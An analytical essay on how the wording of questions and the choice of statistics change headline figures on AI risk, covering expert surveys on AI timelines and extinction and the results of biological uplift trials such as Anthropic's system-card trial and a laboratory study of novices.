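FRI's survey asked people to give probabilities. Psychologists have also studied how people react when they read them, and those results at first seem to contradict FRI's. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin et al., 2011) found that a risk stated as 1 in X, such as 1 in 12, seemed larger and more worrying than the same risk stated with a larger numerator, such as 10 in 120. In FRI's survey, respondents gave much lower estimates in the 1-in-X format.

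The effect is real but not large. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, tried to replicate it five times and found no statistically significant difference in three. When they pooled their results with earlier ones, the average effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the effect of the industry breakdown on how threatening AI seemed.

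The two findings are compatible because the tasks were reversed. Pighin and colleagues fixed the probability and measured how large the risk felt, while FRI's respondents started with a feeling about extinction and had to find a probability to match. If "1 in 1,000" feels like a bigger risk than "0.1%", someone using the 1-in-X format has to choose a larger X, and so a lower probability, to convey that extinction is very unlikely. The 1-in-X effect would therefore lower the answers in FRI's survey. But a shift of 0.4 standard deviations in how a risk feels is unlikely to explain a 750,000-fold drop by itself.

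People tend to neglect denominators, as in Yamagishi's study of death rates, and this may partly explain why the answers could move so far. In the 1-in-X format the numerator is always 1, so the answer depends entirely on the denominator. Someone with little feeling for the difference between 15,000 and 15 million can add three zeros without noticing that they have made the risk a thousand times smaller.

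Findings on denominators are mixed, though. In three experiments, Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judged an unlikely event to be less likely when they saw its probability in smaller numbers, such as 1 in 20, than in larger ones, such as 10 in 200. Denominator neglect predicts this result, since ten chances look like more than one, but it is the reverse of the 1-in-X effect. One possible reason for the difference is that Pighin and colleagues studied medical risks, where a reader might picture the "1" as a particular patient, perhaps themselves. A writer who changes "10 in 200" to "1 in 20" can't be sure whether readers will judge the risk to be higher or lower.

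### Annual and cumulative risk

Every probability of this kind also needs a period. If an event has the same probability r in each of n years, provided that it hasn't happened already, its probability over the whole period is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n, so r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

From 2026 to 2100 is 74 years. A 10% risk over that time is about 0.14% a year.

| Risk by 2100 | Risk per decade | Risk per year | Per year, as 1 in X |
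|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.07% | 1 in 1,443 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.14% | 1 in 703 |
| 50% | 8.9% | 0.93% | 1 in 107 |
| 90% | 27% | 3.1% | 1 in 33 |

Dividing the total risk by the number of years gives nearly the correct annual rate when the risk is small, but not when it is large. Dividing 90% by 74 gives 1.2% a year, well under half the correct rate, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier years.

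These conversions are equivalent only if the risk is the same every year, and many people who worry about AI don't think it is. Someone might instead put the risk at 1% a year for ten years and zero afterwards. That adds up to 9.6% by 2100, almost the same total as in the table's second row, but the risk in each of the first ten years is seven times as high. A reader can't tell from the total alone which view the forecaster holds.

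The period a forecast covers can also affect how much forecasters appear to disagree. A later FRI project compared two groups, averaging 11 people each, one concerned about AI and one sceptical. The concerned group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. For the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30% for a broader set of bad outcomes, which included extinction and the loss of at least half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, a little over 2% would fall before 2100. The sceptics therefore seem to expect most of the danger later, although an unknown part of the difference between their two estimates comes from the broader definition.

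Examples of known risks also need to cover a period similar to the one in the question. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's annual risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million, or about 1 in 100,000 over 80 years. FRI's figure for lightning, 1 in 300,000, covers a whole lifetime, so it fairly matches a question about the rest of the century. The annual figure would have been about 1 in 24 million, and people who anchored on it might have given even lower estimates.

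Bonner and Newell's participants rated causes of death as somewhat riskier when they saw yearly figures instead of daily ones. An older study found a similar effect on what people planned to do. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) put the risk of death on a single car trip in the United States at about 1 in 3.5 million and the risk of disabling injury at about 1 in 100,000. Over 50 years and some 40,000 trips, these risks add up to about 1% and 33%. Of the people who read the lifetime figures, 39% expected to use seat belts more often, compared with 10% of those who read the single-trip figures.

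Both groups could have been right about a single trip, since no one trip is very dangerous. But a driver who decides before each trip that the risk is too small to bother with still faces the full 1% risk across all of them. A 10% risk of extinction by 2100 can be divided in the same way. At a constant rate, it is about 1 in 256,000 a day, so each day would carry slightly more risk than the lifetime risk of being killed by lightning.

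## Expert surveys: how the question sets the headline number

AI researchers know far more about AI than the graduates whose median estimate of extinction risk fell 750,000-fold, but their answers also depend on how a question is worded. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It randomly assigns different versions of many questions, so each survey also tests how wording affects the answers. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at everything by either 2047 or 2116, depending on the version of the question.

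### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Researchers can ask experts how likely an event is by a given year (a fixed-years question) or by what year the event reaches a given probability (a fixed-probabilities question).

Suppose F(t) is the probability that someone gives to an event happening within t years. The answer to a fixed-years question might be F(20), while the answer to a fixed-probabilities question might be the t at which F(t) is 50%. Both answers come from the same curve, so someone who answers "50%" when asked about 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance.

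Each researcher in AI Impacts' surveys sees only one of the two forms. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should produce roughly the same curve, but in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers they did not. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the forms logically equivalent but report that the form affected answers to every prediction question, with fixed-years questions producing systematically later dates.

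Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The even-chance date was 34 years away on the fixed-years form and 17 years away on the fixed-probabilities form.

Those two figures come from curves fitted to the answers, but the gap is just as large in the answers themselves. Adamczewski (2024) gives the medians in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

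| Fixed-probabilities question | Median answer | Fixed-years question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Researchers who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were asked for the chance within a fixed period gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

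A 2024 survey on a different subject, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), found much less disagreement between the forms. It asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel from its own point of view. With fixed dates, the researchers' median probability was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. With fixed probabilities, their median dates were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The answers for the next few decades were consistent, and the fitted dates for a 50% chance did not differ significantly between the forms, but the probabilities for 2100 differed by 20 percentage points.

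One likely reason is that the fixed-probabilities form had no "never" option, as Dreksler and colleagues point out. When they asked separately, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and the mean was 29%. If someone puts that chance above 10%, their probability that AI will have subjective experience never reaches 90%, so when asked for the year it does, they have to skip the question or give a year that is too early. This can't fully explain the gap in AI Impacts' surveys, where people typed their answers and some wrote "never".

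Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates for AI, but *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* offers some indirect evidence. A quantile is the value that a quantity has a stated probability of falling below, so a fixed-probabilities question asks for quantiles. The study's 1,147 participants answered 36 forecasting questions both by giving quantiles and by assigning probabilities to five ranges chosen in advance. Their skill with quantiles was more consistent from question to question and better predicted how well they did on other questions. However, they also made more errors with quantiles and showed more signs of not understanding the task.

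Consistent scores help a tournament organiser identify good forecasters, but they don't show whether 17 or 34 years is closer to the truth. Grace and her co-authors give both forms of the question equal weight. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. The result for 2023 was 2047, or 24 years away, a date that neither group gave.

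### Every task and every occupation

Some researchers in the 2023 survey were asked about occupations instead of tasks. They estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what is feasible, not what companies would adopt. The answers to the two questions have differed widely in every survey with published dates.

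| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap also depends on the probability. In 2023, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart.

The researchers' answers put full automation of occupations later than automation of every task. But if an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation of occupations should come no later. It could come earlier, since some tasks, such as settling a quarrel between friends, aren't part of anyone's job.

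Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable and say they don't know what causes the gap. The answers could be consistent if an occupation is more than its tasks. A hospital doctor, for example, also has to decide which task comes next and take responsibility when something goes wrong. But deciding what to do next is arguably a task too, and the definition of occupations excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself.

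Another difference is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", but this probably explains little of the gap. In Adamczewski's figures, the chance of automating every occupation by 2047 is just under 20%, compared with 50% for every task. Even if the two events were the same and a disruption would rule them out completely, researchers would need to think a disruption before 2047 was more than 60% likely for the assumption to explain the whole gap.

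The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers asked about occupations gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. They therefore already had a hard case in mind, while nobody had asked the other group to think of the hardest task.

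Answers about individual tasks suggest that people do overlook the hardest ones. Researchers in the same survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That is three years longer than the estimate for AI doing all tasks. Different people answered the two questions, and the definitions of feasibility differed slightly, so this isn't proof. AI Impacts could test the explanation by asking some people to name the hardest task before they give a date for all of them.

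### One date from two questions

When journalists give a date from the survey, they usually give only the earlier one, which is for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* also gives only the earlier date.

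Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions so that readers can't pick the date that suits them. He also replaces the average of the researchers' curves with their median. His table compares the results with those from the original method.

| Question | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
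| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 2110 for occupations is slightly earlier than the published 2116. His combined 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question because he switched to the median; combining the questions can't explain it. Some researchers think full automation is centuries away or impossible. Their curves hold down an average for a very long time, but they don't affect a median once most other researchers are confident. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice.

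Combining the questions makes sense if they are about the same event. If they aren't, 2073 isn't a forecast of either event. His other recommendation, to show how much researchers disagree, is easier to accept. By his method, the middle half of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

Wording matters less for judging whether opinions have changed. If it makes answers later by a similar amount in each survey, the change between surveys can still be informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, which AI Impacts summarised as a drop of one to five decades. Even the question form that produced the later answer in 2023 gave 34 years, below the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

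Surveys can be compared directly only if the questions stay the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that much of the data from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues isn't directly comparable, because Zhang's team had reworded many questions. AI Impacts kept its own questions nearly identical for its newest edition, but it ran that survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so the forecasts were about 21 months old when they appeared. The forecast date for tasks had previously moved by 13 years in 14 months.

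### Conditional forecasts

A forecast can also come with a condition that disappears from the headline. In June 2026, FRI published a panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median date was 2050, but only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely. The probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore

P(by 2050) = P(by 2100) × P(by 2050, given arrival by 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

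The panel's figures imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, whereas "Experts expect AGI by 2050" suggests an even chance. The 40% estimate is approximate because the panellist who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

The panel's unconditional even-chance date must be later than 2050, because it is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The two published figures aren't enough to work out that year, because they don't show how quickly the conditional probability rises after 2050.

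Conditions affect estimates of risk in the same way. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Someone who answered 50% but gave that assumption only a 20% chance of being true might put the overall risk as low as 10%.

### Median, mean and share

AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways in 2023. Each researcher saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

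| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The question about control has a higher median and mean answer than the general question. It should not, because it covers only some of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap between the means is larger than chance alone would usually produce, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Naming a cause may have raised the answers by making the outcome easier to imagine.

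The choice of statistic matters even more than the choice of wording. Across the three extinction questions, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers answered 10% or more. The highest share must belong to the question about control, because a median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher. For the general question in the table's first row, the share was therefore between 41% and 50%. A journalist could choose among three accurate headlines about that one question:

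| Statistic | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | Typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk of catastrophe |
| Mean | 16.2% | AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 16% on average |
| Share answering 10% or more | 41% to 50% | Over four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe |

All three can be true at once. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 16.3%, and four of them answered 10% or more. As in the public polls, the highest answers pull up the mean. If the person who answered 80% had said 20%, the mean would drop to 10.3%, but the median and the share answering 10% or more would stay the same.

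Differences among very low answers have little effect on the mean. Adamczewski illustrates this with two forecasters. If one says 10% and the other 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second forecaster cuts that estimate tenfold, to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasters is the square root of the product of their odds, would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, however worried everyone else is, and surveys like this one usually include a few zeros.

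People might also write 5% when they mean something much smaller, as the public may have done in FRI's first survey. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace argues that this is unlikely, because someone who thought the probability was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

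The point about whole numbers isn't very reassuring, because the graduates' median answer in FRI's first survey was also 5%, and it still fell sharply in the follow-up. The evidence about researchers who have thought more about the risk is stronger, since they have had more time to compare extinction with other unlikely events. But people who expect a serious risk may also be more inclined to think about it. Giving AI researchers FRI's follow-up questions would be a more direct test. Grace notes that the effect has been observed only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more reliable.

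### Half of AI researchers and the aeroplane

The best-known headline figure from these surveys is the share of researchers who put the risk at or above a given level. In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in *The New York Times* that half of the more than 700 researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. They compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone on board.

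The claim probably comes from the 2022 question about control, which had a median of 10%. Only 162 of the survey's 738 participants answered that question. Another 149 answered the general question about AI advances, with a median of 5%. The question about long-run effects gives the claim broader support, since 48% of researchers in 2022 put at least 10% on an extremely bad outcome. By 2023 that share had fallen to 38%, and only the question about control still had a majority answering 10% or more.

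A median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher and at least half were 10% or lower. A calmer headline, "Half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or less", would therefore have been just as accurate.

The plane gives readers a familiar standard for acceptable risk. Few people have a sense of what a 10% chance of extinction means, but most people know they wouldn't board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison doesn't depend much on the exact number. If the other half of the engineers saw no risk, the average estimate would still be at least 5%, or one crash in 20 flights.

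The comparison with aircraft engineers depends on the engineers knowing what they are talking about. Aircraft engineers can use test results and records of earlier flights, while AI researchers are judging something that has never happened. The researchers' median estimate doubled when the question named a cause. Most of them had also not built the systems in question. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published conference papers, and 82% of respondents to the 2016 survey, which drew on the same two conferences as the 2022 survey, worked in academia.

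The plane comparison also changes the decision. A passenger can easily stay at home and faces the whole risk within a few hours, whereas the survey question set no time limit and nobody can individually opt out of AI development. Giving up a flight is also a much smaller loss than giving up the benefits that many of the same researchers expect from AI. In 2023, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The comparison therefore omits most of what a government would have to weigh, although none of these differences makes a 10% risk acceptable.

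### Probabilities and worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI Impacts shouldn't have asked for probabilities in its 2023 survey. They object that the survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and that its questions reveal little about how uncertain or divided researchers are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

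In their own survey, from the summer of 2024, they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, about 3% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

"Only 3% of AI researchers worry most about extinction" and "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" can both be true, because a person can believe in a 5% risk and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Asking for a single worry also keeps every share low. Even the most common answer came from only one person in nine or ten, and O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control, another 4%, separately from existential risk. The two surveys also partly agree. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved,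 false information ranked highest, with 86% of researchers saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The complaint about hidden disagreement applies more to the headlines than to the survey. Grace and colleagues describe wide disagreement on almost every question, and they collected the individual answers that let Adamczewski measure it. The complaint about special knowledge is harder to dismiss, because researchers with reliable knowledge of the date would not place it twice as far away when the question takes a different form.

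AI Impacts' *FAQ* predates the 2026 paper but answers similar objections. AI Impacts agrees that experts' predictions are inconsistent and should be treated as rough estimates. It still defends asking for them, because even uncertain answers can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. It adds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they state it.

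The *FAQ* also addresses the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

Even the comparison of response rates depends on what counts as a response. AI Impacts contrasts its own 15% with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6%. That team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it and 4,260 (4.3%) were in the final analysis. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so the closest match is 7.6%. Counting only people who finished, the rates were 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues. AI Impacts' response rate was therefore two or three times as high, rather than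 almost four times.

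## Biological-risk trials: multiples, percentage points and the baseline

Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model's help than a control group does without it. Biosecurity researchers run them because they worry that a model could enable someone with little training to make a biological weapon. A trial produces a score or success rate for each group, and writers can report the uplift as the ratio of the two or the difference between them.

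### The scores behind "2.5 times"

In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of an uplift trial in the system card (the safety report that comes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

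| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |

The scores measure how well a plan met the grading criteria, so the 2.53 ratio means that the plans were better, not that 2.53 times as many people could carry one out. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so if one such failure reduced a plan's score to zero, all three groups would score zero and the ratio would be undefined.

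Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Uplift of 5 times was impossible in this trial, because a perfect score is only 4 times the control score of 25%. If "raw uplift" means the difference in scores, 0.8 was also impossible, since it would require a score of 105%.

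A ratio is also very sensitive to errors in a low control score. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.8 times, exactly the lower threshold. The difference would have grown only from 38 to 40.5 points. With so few people in each group, chance could easily change the control score by that much.

Few other developers had comparable figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven companies, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

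### Equal ratios and unequal effects

A ratio doesn't show how often people succeed without AI. In both of the hypothetical cases below, AI triples the success rate.

| Success rate without and with AI | Ratio | Difference | Ratio of the odds | Extra successes among 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 points | 3 | 20 |
| 25% and 75% | 3 | 50 points | 9 | 5,000 |

If N people make an attempt, p is their success rate without AI, and R is the ratio, then

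extra successes = N × p × (R − 1).

A trial that reports only R therefore leaves out two of the three numbers that determine the harm. A small difference isn't necessarily reassuring either, because twenty extra successes would be a disaster if each could start an epidemic.

Ratios are still worth reporting because, in medicine, relative measures are on average more consistent than absolute ones, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*. If a drug halves the risk of death from 20% to 10% in very ill patients, the better guess for patients with a 2% risk is that their risk will fall to 1%, since it cannot fall by 10 percentage points.

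A similar argument might apply to uplift, because real attackers face obstacles that a trial leaves out and would presumably succeed much less often than the trial's participants. An analyst could then multiply a separate estimate of the real success rate by the trial's ratio. But nobody has shown that the ratio is the same in a planning exercise and an actual attempt. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world.

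### One laboratory trial and several headlines

Anthropic describes trials based on written plans as much weaker proxies for real situations, which also depend on hands-on skill and access to materials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that used non-hazardous substitutes for dangerous material.

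The preregistered main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), and the ratio was 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

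The trial ruled out the effect it was designed to detect if that effect is stated in percentage points, but not if it is stated as a ratio. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of 21.6 points or a factor of 2.1. The confidence interval for the difference excludes 21.6 points, but the interval for the ratio includes 2.1. Only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, so doubling their success rate would have added only 6.6 points. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

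The choice between ratios and differences can also change which task appears to show the largest effect. The success rates for most tasks in this table are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 3.8 points |
| Virus production (harmless substitute) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 6.3 points |
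| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.6 points |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 4.2 points |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | −2.8 points |

Of the five results, RNA quantification ranks first by ratio and fourth by difference, while cell culture ranks third by ratio and has by far the largest difference. None of the five was statistically significant, though cell culture came close (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell-culture result was significant, at 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without.

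Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. The model estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. It also gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The model can reverse the direction of the raw result because it uses evidence from the other tasks to adjust an estimate based on only nine successes.

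The 1.42 is also a per-task figure. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, completing all three would be 2.9 times as likely. The model's own estimate for the whole workflow is 1.32, so a reader who applied 1.42 to the workflow, or multiplied it across tasks, would get a higher figure than the model does.

A journalist could support at least three headlines with these results: "AI gives novices no significant help in the laboratory", "Novices with AI are 21% less likely to finish", and "AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful at laboratory tasks". The design best supports the first, provided the article gives the counts and the interval, because Hong and colleagues fixed the endpoint in advance and assigned the groups at random. The second rests on a difference of one person. The third is a reasonable best guess about a typical task, but it comes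 from an analysis chosen afterwards, and its interval is also compatible with no effect or some reduction in success.

A finding of no significant help doesn't rule out some help, however. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. A trial that measured only progress through the steps would have made AI look much more helpful.

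The laboratory result is compatible with Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4 was available to participants in both trials, but Anthropic's trial measured the quality of written plans, while the laboratory trial measured completed work. Hong and colleagues found that participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models on some tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Neither trial shows how much help a model from late 2026 would give. Most of the models in the laboratory trial dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

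### How relative figures affect readers

The best evidence on how people react to ratios and differences comes from medicine. Suppose 10% of untreated people break a hip within three years, compared with 5% of people who take a drug. The relative risk reduction is 50%, and the absolute risk reduction is 5 percentage points. Doctors also use the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take the drug to prevent one fracture, here 20.

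Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* takes this example from a 2011 review of 35 studies by Akl and colleagues. Relative reductions were more persuasive than absolute reductions by 0.66 standard deviations and seemed larger by 0.41. The effect on persuasiveness is larger than the effect on threat ratings in most of the job-loss experiments. Health professionals and consumers reacted similarly.

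People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations), although the confidence interval was wide. *Evidence based risk communication*, another review, concluded that absolute reductions were better for accuracy, but its studies varied greatly and most were small. The evidence that relative figures are more persuasive is therefore stronger than the evidence that people understand them less well. The persuasive effect also varies in size between experiments, partly because researchers word the two figures differently.

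*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* reports an experiment in which 68% of general practitioners would take a drug that reduced their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, but only 18% would take one that raised their chance of avoiding it from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions fit a fall in risk from 2% to 1%. The second description used absolute figures instead of a relative one, but it also replaced the risk of dying with the chance of surviving. That change may have widened the gap, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the relative figure.

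Readers who see a relative figure without a starting rate have to estimate that rate themselves. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, a study of a live BBC news story, found that people who saw only relative information could, on average, infer the correct absolute risk. This works only if readers as a group have a fair idea of the starting rate, because widespread misconceptions would not cancel out, according to the study.

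Even specialists do not reliably know the baseline success rate in laboratory uplift trials, and newspaper readers are unlikely to know it better. In a forecasting study that accompanied Hong and colleagues' trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks, almost twice the actual 6.6%.

People may not use the starting rate even when it is stated. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, most dentists misjudged the benefit of a treatment for gum disease in both formats. Many thought a 25% reduction meant that 25 in 100 patients would avoid losing several teeth. Only 4 in 100 would have lost them without treatment, so the treatment would help 1 in 100.

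These findings may not transfer directly to biological risk. The experiments mostly asked people whether they would accept or recommend a treatment, while uplift trials measure a danger that readers can't personally accept or refuse. None of the studies in the Cochrane review involved policymakers, the people most likely to act on an uplift figure, and none measured behaviour. Still, someone who hears that AI triples the chance of making a weapon will probably be more alarmed than someone who hears that it adds 0.2 percentage points.

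### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

All these ratios and differences depend on what the control group can use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that analysts should assess a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools allow. A model that gives correct instructions for something dangerous adds little risk if anyone can find the same instructions with a search engine. Anthropic similarly compares AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it takes to be the internet.

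The difficulty is that each new model becomes part of what already exists. In the hypothetical series below, people succeed 5% of the time with the original tools, and each model makes success 1.2 times as likely as it was with the previous model.

| Tools | Success rate | Ratio to the previous row | Ratio to the original tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 5.0% | | 1 |
| Model 1 | 6.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
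| Model 2 | 7.2% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Model 3 | 8.6% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Model 4 | 10.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Model 5 | 12.4% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

If a company blocked a release only when the new model at least doubled the success rate, it would approve all five models if it compared each with the one before. If it compared each with the original tools instead, it would block the fourth. The same problem arises between companies when each includes its competitors' latest models in the baseline.

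Anthropic's figures show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its system card gives an uplift of 1.53 times for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also compared with the internet. Dividing 2.53 by 1.53 suggests that scores with Opus 4 were about 1.65 times those with Sonnet 3.7. That would look well below the threshold of 2.8, whereas 2.53 was close enough for Anthropic to add safeguards. The comparison is rough because the company tested the two models in different rounds.

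Companies can avoid the problem by fixing the baseline at a particular date. Anthropic's 2025 system card measures success against what people could achieve with tools available in 2023. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework uses tools available in 2021. Anthropic's system card also warns of a "frog-boiling effect", in which changes are so gradual that people fail to notice an important threshold has been crossed. So when Opus 4 scored about the same as Sonnet 3.7 on a biology test, Anthropic did not treat the result as strong evidence of safety.

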